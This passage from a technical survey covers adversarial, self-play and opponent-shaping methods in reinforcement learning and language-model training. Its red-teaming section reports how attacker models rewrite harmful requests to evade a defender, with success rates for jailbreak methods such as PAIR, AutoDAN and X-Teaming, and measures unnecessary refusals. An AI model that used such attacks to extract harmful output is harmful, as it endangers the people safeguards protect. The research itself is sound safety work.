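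- **The agent has no best response.** Suppose training starts with K = −6.6. The adversary now does have a best response, L = −2.56. If the agent then trains against this frozen adversary, it raises K towards −2.92, where m again approaches 1. This time the top of the fraction is negative, so the agent's cost falls without limit. The agent profits from letting the system run away because the adversary has to pay for larger and larger forces.

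Both failures occur with exact gradients, and Zhang and colleagues found that even extremely small steps don't prevent them.

Their remedy starts from a K for which the worst-case cost is finite. It finds the adversary's best response to the current K, changes K by one small step, and repeats. They prove that this keeps the system stable throughout training and converges to the equilibrium. However, each step requires solving the adversary's whole problem again.

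Pinto and colleagues cap the adversary's force instead of penalizing its use, so the agent in RARL can't gain in this particular way. The example still shows that alternating between good responses isn't safe in general, even when the game has a simple deterministic equilibrium.

### Overfitting to one adversary

An agent can also learn the habits of the adversary it trains with. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls a side wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north against it. It may then fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south.

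The robot needs to prepare for a strong wind that could come from either side but then persists. This requires training against a mixture of adversaries, with one chosen at the start of each episode. Adding ordinary random noise to a single adversary's actions doesn't have the same effect, because gusts from both sides cancel out over time.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train several adversaries alongside the agent and pick one at random for each episode. If the agent adapts too closely to one of them, another can learn to exploit the resulting weakness. The adversaries start from different random networks, and nothing else in the method forces them to differ.

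The test for overfitting was to pair agents with adversaries from other training runs, much like cross-play between cooperative agents. Agents trained with one adversary scored well against that adversary but far worse against those from other runs. Agents trained with three adversaries did well in both cases.

They also tested the agents on eight new combinations of friction for different body parts. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs. The randomized agents trained with varied mass and friction, and the adversaries could change only the agent's actions.

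| Robot | No adversary | Randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against several adversaries clearly helped in the hopper and HalfCheetah but made little difference in the ant. Adding more didn't always help, perhaps because each adversary gets less training when total training is fixed. In the hopper, test results improved up to three adversaries and then began to decline.

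Randomization did best on two of the three robots and worst on HalfCheetah, where the agent had learned to do well at low friction at the expense of other conditions. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the training range for friction from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomization became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too. The choice of range matters a great deal because an average can hide poor results in part of the range.

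### Adversaries that are too strong

Pinto and colleagues warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from succeeding. The agent then receives the same poor reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to control a hopper robot while an adversary added forces to the robot's joints. They raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the agent's over 300 iterations. Once the adversary reached full strength, the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

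Even a weaker adversary can cause problems if it learns faster than the agent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* notes that systems that are hard to stabilise are easier to learn to disrupt than to control. This imbalance can make the final policy less robust. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses this by changing the adversary's objective to account for how much disturbance it uses. Its experiments found better resistance to forces and changes in mass, most clearly in a double-pendulum task.

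Better training can't remove all excessive caution, because some of it comes from the worst-case objective itself.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose an agent must choose between two policies without knowing which of two environments it will face. A policy's regret in an environment is the most that any policy could earn there minus what this policy earns.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
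|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Best possible | 10 | 1 | – | – |

Maximin, the rule behind ordinary worst-case training, picks B because its worst payoff is higher. B scores 9 points less than A in the first environment and 1 point more in the second. Minimax regret picks A because its maximum regret is smaller. Randomization with equal probabilities also picks A, which averages 5 compared with B's 1. A has the higher average whenever the first environment is more than 10% likely.

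If the agent can randomize between the policies, maximin still always picks B. Minimax regret picks A 90% of the time, which lowers the largest expected regret from 1 to 0.9.

Minimax regret can still favour caution. If A earned −100 in the second environment, its regret there would be 101, and the rule would pick B. A bad result adds no regret only when no policy could have avoided it. If a third environment gave every policy a payoff of 0, the worst payoff of both A and B would be 0, and maximin would no longer distinguish between them. Both would have zero regret there, so minimax regret would still pick A.

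### Environment design with PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues use minimax regret to generate training environments automatically. Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks:

- The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to use.
- The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same tasks.
- The adversary designs the environments, for example by placing the walls and the goal in a maze.

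Calculating regret exactly would require the best possible policy for each environment. PAIRED instead estimates regret as the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's. The protagonist learns to reduce this difference, while the antagonist and the environment generator learn to increase it.

Neither agent earns any reward in an impossible maze, so the adversary gains nothing from building one. It does best with a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If faster solutions earn more, it also has an incentive to choose the easiest such maze. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

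In two difficult maze designs unlike those in training, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained with an ordinary worst-case adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes failed every time. Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten trials each. PAIRED also avoided the hopper's collapse to zero reward.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if all three networks are at an equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary couldn't do better by changing their strategies together. Without the second condition, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. This is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. If both agents fail a solvable maze, their estimated regret is zero, so the adversary has no incentive to keep using that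 maze.

### Recent comparisons with randomization

Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust methods with six standard ones under 220 changes to simulated tasks. The robust methods led by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level of change and 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale set by reference scores for each task. Both groups did worse as the changes grew. These averages count randomization as a robust method, so they don't show whether training against an adversary is better.

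The methods seem to have different strengths. A randomized agent did best when the robot's physics changed or its actions were delayed. An agent trained with an adversary that distorted its observations did best when observations or actions changed. But the two agents used different underlying learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference. When several kinds of change occurred at once, the adversarially trained agent kept less than half of its normal score.

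Chen and colleagues compared plain randomization with SPiDR, a more pessimistic method that penalizes uncertain safety outcomes, on a task where a robot arm opens a drawer. Both achieved 99.6% of the possible performance. SPiDR kept joint strain within a limit in 84% of episodes, while the randomized agent never did. The randomized agent was trained without this limit, so the result mainly shows the value of including safety in the training objective.

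*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that randomizing training conditions over a narrow range often helped, but widening the range could reduce the gain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained on widely varying conditions may choose actions that are safe in all of them, and so lose speed or precision under normal ones.

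Together with the 2020 results, these comparisons favour randomization when the designer knows which conditions will vary and roughly by how much. An adversary is more useful when the dangerous conditions are hard to list in advance, but it makes training less reliable.

### What the guarantee covers

An equilibrium policy's guarantee covers only the disturbances the adversary is allowed to use. For instance, an adversary that can push a hopper's foot with limited force may be unable to reproduce the effect of a broken joint or a delayed sensor.

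Vinitsky and colleagues note that their adversaries probably couldn't reproduce the changes in mass and friction used in the paper's tests. The good results on those tests are evidence that robustness can carry over to new conditions, but the equilibrium guarantee doesn't explain them.

The guarantee also requires an equilibrium, and none of these methods is known to reach one with neural networks. The agent's reward against its final training adversary can be much higher than its worst-case reward, as the swapped adversaries showed. Training new adversaries against the frozen agent is a better test of worst-case reward, though it has the same limits as any estimate of exploitability.

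In PAIRED, even an exact equilibrium limits only regret. In the two-environment example, Policy A's regret never exceeds 1, but its reward can still be zero.

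## Self-play and preference games in language-model training

A language model is a policy too, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers usually train it further against something fixed, such as a reward model, a set of problems or a list of known attacks. Researchers have tried replacing each of these with an opponent that improves along with the model.

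### Preferences that no score can fit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each response y a score r(y), usually under the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))),

where P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses. If the formula holds, comparing responses is a transitive game, so the highest-scoring response is the best reply to every other.

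*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of preferences that no scores can fit. Three equally large groups of people compare responses A, B and C. The first group always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. Each group chooses at random between the other pairs. In the whole population, B beats A with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and A beats C and C beats B with the same probability. Scores would have to satisfy r(B) > r(A) > r(C) > r(B), which is impossible. The best-fitting scores are all equal and predict 50% for every pair.

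Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses and estimates P(y ≻ y′) directly. It then looks for the policy that solves

max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′).

Both players choose from the same responses, so the value of this game is one half. This means that people prefer the solution's responses to those of any other policy at least half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a von Neumann winner. In the example, this policy gives each response a third of the time.

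Small changes in the population show how the two objectives differ. The table assumes equal numbers of comparisons for each pair.

| Size of the three groups | RLHF policy | Equilibrium policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 35%, 35% | Always A | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | Always B | 30%, 30%, 40% |

In both rows, another response beats the RLHF policy in 65% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues believe the mixture better reflects the diversity of preferences. That is partly a value judgement, since each user still gets a single response, drawn without regard to the user's group.

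Even when preferences contain no cycle, people can prefer the policy with the lower average score. Suppose one policy's responses always score 0, while another's score 10 in 40% of cases and −3 in the rest. The second has the higher average score, 2.2, but under the Bradley-Terry formula people prefer it only 43% of the time. An unrestricted policy would always give the response that scores 10, so the conflict arises only when the available policies are limited.

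### The Nash-MD update

Munos and colleagues add a penalty, with strength τ, for distance from a reference policy μ, usually the model before this stage of training. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps with step size η:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference: π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
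2. Raise the probability of responses that beat the blend: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^μ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t^μ)).

This method is close to magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet, except that the opponent is the blend instead of the current policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy converges, so training doesn't require storing past policies, which would take a lot of memory with large language models. If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the regularized equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound doesn't depend on the probability of the reference policy's rarest response, which is tiny for long texts, whereas the guaranteed convergence speed of MTPO, a related method that plays against the current policy, does.

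The penalty changes the equilibrium. Suppose there are only two responses and people prefer the first one 60% of the time. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives the first response. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of τ = 0.1, it gives the first response only 73% of the time.

For a neural network, the program draws one response from the current model π and one from a blend of π and the fixed starting model μ, given by π^(1−β) · μ^β, then uses the preference model's output as the reward. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary self-play, and β = 1 trains a best response to the starting model. Munos and colleagues compared these settings on a text summarization task, with a separate language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred each model.

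| β | Against the starting model | Against the self-play model | Against an RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% | 28.4% |
| 1 (best response) | 94.3% | 21.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained as a best response did worst even against its own training opponent. A true best response could not do worse there than another policy, so either training fell short or the judge disagreed with the preference model used in training. One likely cause is that a model learns little once it wins nearly every comparison. The result is better evidence against using a weak fixed opponent than against the best-response objective itself. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all the preference-game methods and say the experiment wasn't meant to show that any method is superior.

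The model with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others in the comparison, but this doesn't show that it reached an equilibrium, because the pool may not include an opponent that would beat it. A better test would be to freeze the model and train a new one to beat it under the same preference model. Any win rate above 50% would be a lower bound on how often the frozen model can be beaten. People would still have to judge the responses, since an equilibrium under the preference model would reflect that model's errors.

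Later methods have adapted other remedies for cycling. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which treats preference optimization as a game in which players take turns, cites magnetic, extragradient and no-regret versions. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights can reach the original game's equilibrium without a penalty. After an initial phase, the latest policy's error shrinks by a constant factor per step, and that factor depends on the game. This result is compatible with the earlier proof that the same method can be extremely slow in some games.

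The theorem requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. This condition can't hold if the responses include every possible text, because no equilibrium includes gibberish that loses to everything. Faster convergence doesn't guarantee better answers. The benefit over RLHF depends partly on how often real preferences form cycles, which Munos and colleagues describe as a long-standing research question.

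### SPIRAL and games as training tasks

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to win games against itself to improve its general reasoning. The model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move, and it received a reward of 1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game.

In many games, one seat has an advantage. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of results for each game and seat and subtracted it from the reward, so that the model wasn't rewarded for having the better seat. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

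Training ran for 400 steps, which took about 25 hours on eight H100 chips for the smallest model. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The imitation column gives the scores of models trained on 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before training | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
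| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains were large only for the first three, which are base models, without a separate stage of instruction tuning. Some of their improvement may come from learning how to present an answer, which many kinds of training could teach. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, so the other two games added little.

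Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Playing against random moves made training collapse. Playing against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite helped at first, but progress levelled off and the final gains were smaller than with self-play. The win rates were as follows:

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against its own copy from 16 steps earlier |
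|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the first column of results as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini instead of continuing to learn. But ordinary learning would also raise the win rate, and Gemini still won or drew more than a third of the games. A steady 51% win rate against a recent copy could mean improvement, cycling or no change. The case for self-play therefore depends on the benchmark scores.

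In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base and got worse results than the original paper. The trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, compared with 50% for the untrained model, a difference of two problems. The original paper reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The rerun is weak evidence that SPIRAL doesn't work, because the test is small and Feng and colleagues' training runs took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 200 on faster chips for the original. Their own method reached 60% by having GPT-4 grade the reasoning and giving more weight to games with abstract, general arguments.

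Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, separated the effect of self-play from that of imitating a stronger model. They first trained each model on Qwen3-32B's reasoning, using either the three SPIRAL games or an equal amount of logic, tracking and mathematics problems. The models trained on games then continued with SPIRAL's form of self-play. These are averages over 13 benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Imitation, other problems | Imitation, SPIRAL games | Then self-play |
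|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Self-play added between 0.2 and 1.9 points, which in three of the four models was far less than imitation added. This is consistent with the original result, because a model that has already learned from a stronger one has less left to gain. But it suggests that much of the improvement doesn't require an opponent.

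Li and colleagues then had a language model write 26 more games and checked them by having a second model program each game independently from the same rules. With these games and a better way of estimating the expected result in each seat, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points. With SPIRAL's original estimate, scores on the larger set of games peaked early, then stayed well below their starting level for most of the run. Variety also seems to help in the imitation stage, where raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 lifted the average from 59.1 to 63.5 with the same amount of data.

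None of these experiments aimed to reach an equilibrium. SPIRAL's published settings include no penalty for distance from a reference policy, and plain self-play can cycle in Kuhn poker. Kuhn poker is small enough that researchers could easily check how close the model is to equilibrium by sampling its moves in every situation and calculating its exploitability exactly. Low exploitability would still be little evidence about the model's reasoning, which the training was meant to improve.

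### Attackers and defenders

Developers test safety by red teaming, or searching for prompts that make a model produce harmful responses. They usually then train the model on the attacks they found. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained attack and defence together with a method called Self-RedTeam.

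One model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender responds without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier decides the result. The attacker wins if the defender responds harmfully or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified game, in which an unsafe response scores −1 for the defender, a safe one between 0 and 1, and a refusal 0. Because a defender can always score 0 by refusing, an equilibrium defender must average at least 0 on every prompt the attacker could send. Liu and colleagues conclude that all its responses are safe. That conclusion is too strong for a model that samples its responses, because on a prompt the attacker never uses, an equilibrium defender could respond unsafely up to half the time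 and still average 0 if its other responses scored 1. Liu and colleagues also state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

They compared self-play with training the defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. Some versions also included ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of the model's answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first three columns of figures give attack success rates on disguised harmful requests from three benchmarks, so lower is better. The last two show how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful, and how often a judge preferred its answers to ordinary requests over GPT-4o's.

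| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | Wins against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 9.4% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed prompts and conversations | 12.2% | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and conversations | 8.0% | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

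Self-play made the model safer on all three benchmarks but also led to a few more unnecessary refusals. On a fourth set of disguised requests, the two versions trained with conversations were about equal.

The comparison probably overstates the value of an opponent that learns, because the fixed prompts were plainly worded requests, while the self-play defender also faced disguised ones. A fixed set of disguised attacks might have closed part of the gap. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against several defenders at once and includes a comparison with frozen attackers.

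The evidence is clearer that training against a fixed opponent makes an attacker's tactics less varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

By the end of training, the defender gave harmless responses to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. An equilibrium requires it to withstand other attackers too. Liu and colleagues tried three automated methods that adapt to the model they attack, and all three still succeeded often against the 14-billion-parameter model:

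| Attack method | Before | After self-play and conversations |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeatedly refines one prompt) | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (optimizes one prompt) | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| X-Teaming (plans a whole conversation) | 76% | 66% |

Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks are outside the game its defender learned. The other two methods use single prompts, so their success is good evidence that training did not reach a safe equilibrium. As with any trained attacker, these success rates are lower bounds on what the best attack could achieve. Training several new attackers against the frozen defender, with a stated budget, would give a tighter bound.

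*GPT-Red* describes a training pattern in which the attacker finds a strategy, the defender learns to resist it, and the attacker moves on to another. The paper treats this as a sign of healthy learning, but the same pattern would appear if the attacker and defender were cycling, with old attacks starting to work again. Replaying attacks from throughout training against the final defender would help distinguish lasting progress from cycling.

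## Agents that learn while others learn

When all the players in a game keep learning, each one's behaviour influences what the others learn. This matters most when the players' interests only partly conflict. The same training method can then lead to mutual defection, stable cooperation or exploitation, depending on who else is learning.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player always gets more by defecting, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

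Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a payoff t rounds from now counts for γᵗ times as much as one today, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The partner plays tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Since this policy is fixed, finding a best response is a single-agent problem. The partner's next move depends only on the agent's last one, so there are just three courses of play to compare:

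| Agent's play against tit-for-tat | Payoffs by round | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − γ) |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + γ/(1 − γ) |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − γ²) |

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating does at least as well as constant defection when γ is at least 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating between defection and cooperation when 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, which requires γ to be at least 2/3. Cooperation is then a best response to tit-for-tat, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

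Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of γ, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. Always defecting is also the best policy in the worst case, because it guarantees at least 1 per round and no policy can guarantee more when the partner might always defect. Worst-case training therefore produces an agent that defects even when its partner is willing to cooperate. Equilibrium training could end in cooperation or defection, the same selection problem that arises in games with many players.

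Agents that learn independently often end up defecting. A player who cooperates in one round scores 2 points less than by defecting if the partner cooperates, and 1 point less if the partner defects. Cooperating therefore raises the player's long-run score only if it makes the partner more likely to cooperate later. Suppose both players cooperate about half the time, the discount factor γ is 0.96, and the partner reacts only to the player's last move. To make up for the lost points, the partner would have to be about 45 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the player cooperates than after the player defects. Few untrained agents reciprocate that strongly, so both learn to defect.

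### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, that takes the other agent's learning into account. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V¹ and V² their expected total payoffs. An ordinary or "naive" learner changes θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

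V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η∇₂V².

Here Δθ² is the opponent's predicted next learning step, η is its step size, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to θ¹ and θ². For small steps, this gives the update

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²,

where δ is the LOLA agent's own step size. The first term added to θ¹ is ordinary gradient learning. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V² describes how agent 1's policy changes the direction of agent 2's next step, and ∇₂V¹ describes how much agent 1 gains from a step in each direction. In the prisoner's dilemma, this term favours rewarding the partner's cooperation, because the partner will then learn to cooperate more. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping.

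Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of γ = 0.96. In each round, both players got −1 if they cooperated and −2 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
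| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two the other agent uses. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that the opponent uses LOLA, does no better than ordinary LOLA. However, Foerster and colleagues tested only gradient-based rules, and they expect that a broader search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

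"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" estimates the probability of tit-for-tat over 50 training runs at 81.0% for pairs of LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive pairs. The naive agents were less cooperative than the 20.8% suggests, since their payoffs were close to those of constant defection.

LOLA also stops cycling in some zero-sum games. When the payoff is xy and both step sizes are 0.1, two LOLA players make the same updates as the extragradient method, so they spiral in towards the equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents with exact gradients reached the equilibrium policy 98.8% of the time, while naive learners never did.

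LOLA needs the opponent's parameters, or at least an estimate of them based on the opponent's moves. Foerster and colleagues tested the effect of estimation in the Coin Game, where an agent earns a point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. Naive agents took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them.

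### When both agents shape

LOLA assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to steer the other without having to adapt. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that this behaviour can push players away from a Nash equilibrium, because the shaping term may not be zero there even though the ordinary gradient is.

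For example, suppose two firms choose outputs x and y, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 − x − y. Learning settles at the outputs where the updates are zero. For LOLA, η is 0.5.

| Learners | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both naive | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.111, 0.111 |
| Firm 1 uses LOLA | 0.500, 0.250 | 0.125, 0.063 |
| Both use LOLA | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.080, 0.080 |

A LOLA firm raises its output because it expects its rival to respond by producing less. This works against a naive firm. When both firms try it, they overproduce and earn less than two naive learners would, although mutual shaping led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

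Several later methods are meant to fix this. *LOQA* (2024) describes two of them. Stable opponent shaping blends LOLA with a less aggressive rule that has strong convergence guarantees, and COLA is meant to make each agent's assumptions consistent with how the other learns.

Another family of methods treats the opponent's whole learning process as the environment. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a larger game whose state consists of both agents' current parameters. Each step is a full episode of the original game, followed by an update of the opponent. If the opponent's learning rule stays fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this larger game. Shaping the opponent's learning is then best-response training against a fixed learning rule instead of a fixed policy.

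In practice, opponents usually learn from batches of games. In a batch of B games, a single action changes the opponent's update by only about 1/B of the total, so the signal for shaping is easily lost. Meulemans and colleagues add up these small effects across the batch. They report that an earlier method, model-free opponent shaping, gives too much weight to the current game.

### From extortion to cooperation

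The best way to play against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma is often extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one extortionate policy cooperates with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after only the extorter cooperated
- 7/26 after only the partner cooperated
- 0 after both defected

Whatever the partner plays, the extorter's average payoff over a long game exceeds 1 by three times as much as the partner's does. If the partner always defects, both average 1. If the partner always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extorter averages 3.73. A partner that learns only to increase its own payoff will therefore learn to cooperate, although most of the gain goes to the extorter.

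Two players with this policy eventually get stuck defecting, since neither cooperates after mutual defection. Each then has a reason to offer the other a better deal. Meulemans and colleagues think cooperation emerges this way, with agents first learning to extort naive learners and then becoming more cooperative by trying to extort each other. On this account, training needs both kinds of opponent, because without naive learners, agents have no incentive to move away from constant defection.

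Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, produced the same effect without any special shaping method. Their agents read the full history of a 100-round game and could adapt to an opponent during the game. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and the rest against a fixed opponent with random probabilities of cooperating at the start and after each combination of moves. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they had.

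Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other under two different learning algorithms. They learned to defect when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed opponents or told each agent who its opponent was.

Further tests suggest why. Training against many fixed opponents taught an agent to adapt within a game. Weis and colleagues froze such an agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two extorters then trained together, both became more cooperative. An agent that already knows its opponent's identity doesn't need to adapt in this way, so the other agent has less to exploit. These experiments cover only the prisoner's dilemma, and a wide range of partners may not have the same effect in games with more actions.

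Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025, builds reciprocity into a policy-gradient method. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that the method adds a second term to the advantage (how much better an action is than the agent's average). In a two-player game, this term is the agent's discounted sum of its own past advantages multiplied by the other player's advantage from the current action. The term therefore favours actions that help the other player if the game has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt them if it has gone badly. The method works with PPO and with more than two agents, and it doesn't need to differentiate through anyone's learning step.

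### Exploiting a no-regret learner

A strategic opponent can steer even a no-regret learner, one whose average regret goes to zero. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between such a learner and an "optimizer" who knows how it learns. The paper compares the optimizer's earnings with the Stackelberg value, which the optimizer would earn by publicly committing to a policy and letting a rational opponent choose its best response. In the two-firm example, the lone LOLA firm earns exactly this value.

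The optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. It can sometimes get more from a "mean-based" learner, one that nearly always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, as multiplicative weights does. The table below adapts a game from Deng and colleagues. The optimizer picks the row, and each cell gives the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
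|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer wins only when it plays bottom and the learner plays right, but a rational learner would switch to middle if the optimizer played bottom more than half the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the optimizer can exploit a learner that always picks the best action so far:

1. For 500 rounds, the optimizer plays top. The learner settles on left, whose total reaches 50, while middle falls to −500 and right stays at 0.
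2. The optimizer switches to bottom. After 50 rounds, the total for left has fallen to 0 and the learner moves to right.
3. For the remaining 450 rounds, the learner stays with right, because middle needs that long to recover from −500. The optimizer earns 2 in each round.

The optimizer earns about 900 points, or 0.9 per round, instead of 0. The learner ends with about 0 points, as much as any single action would have earned, so it has almost no regret.

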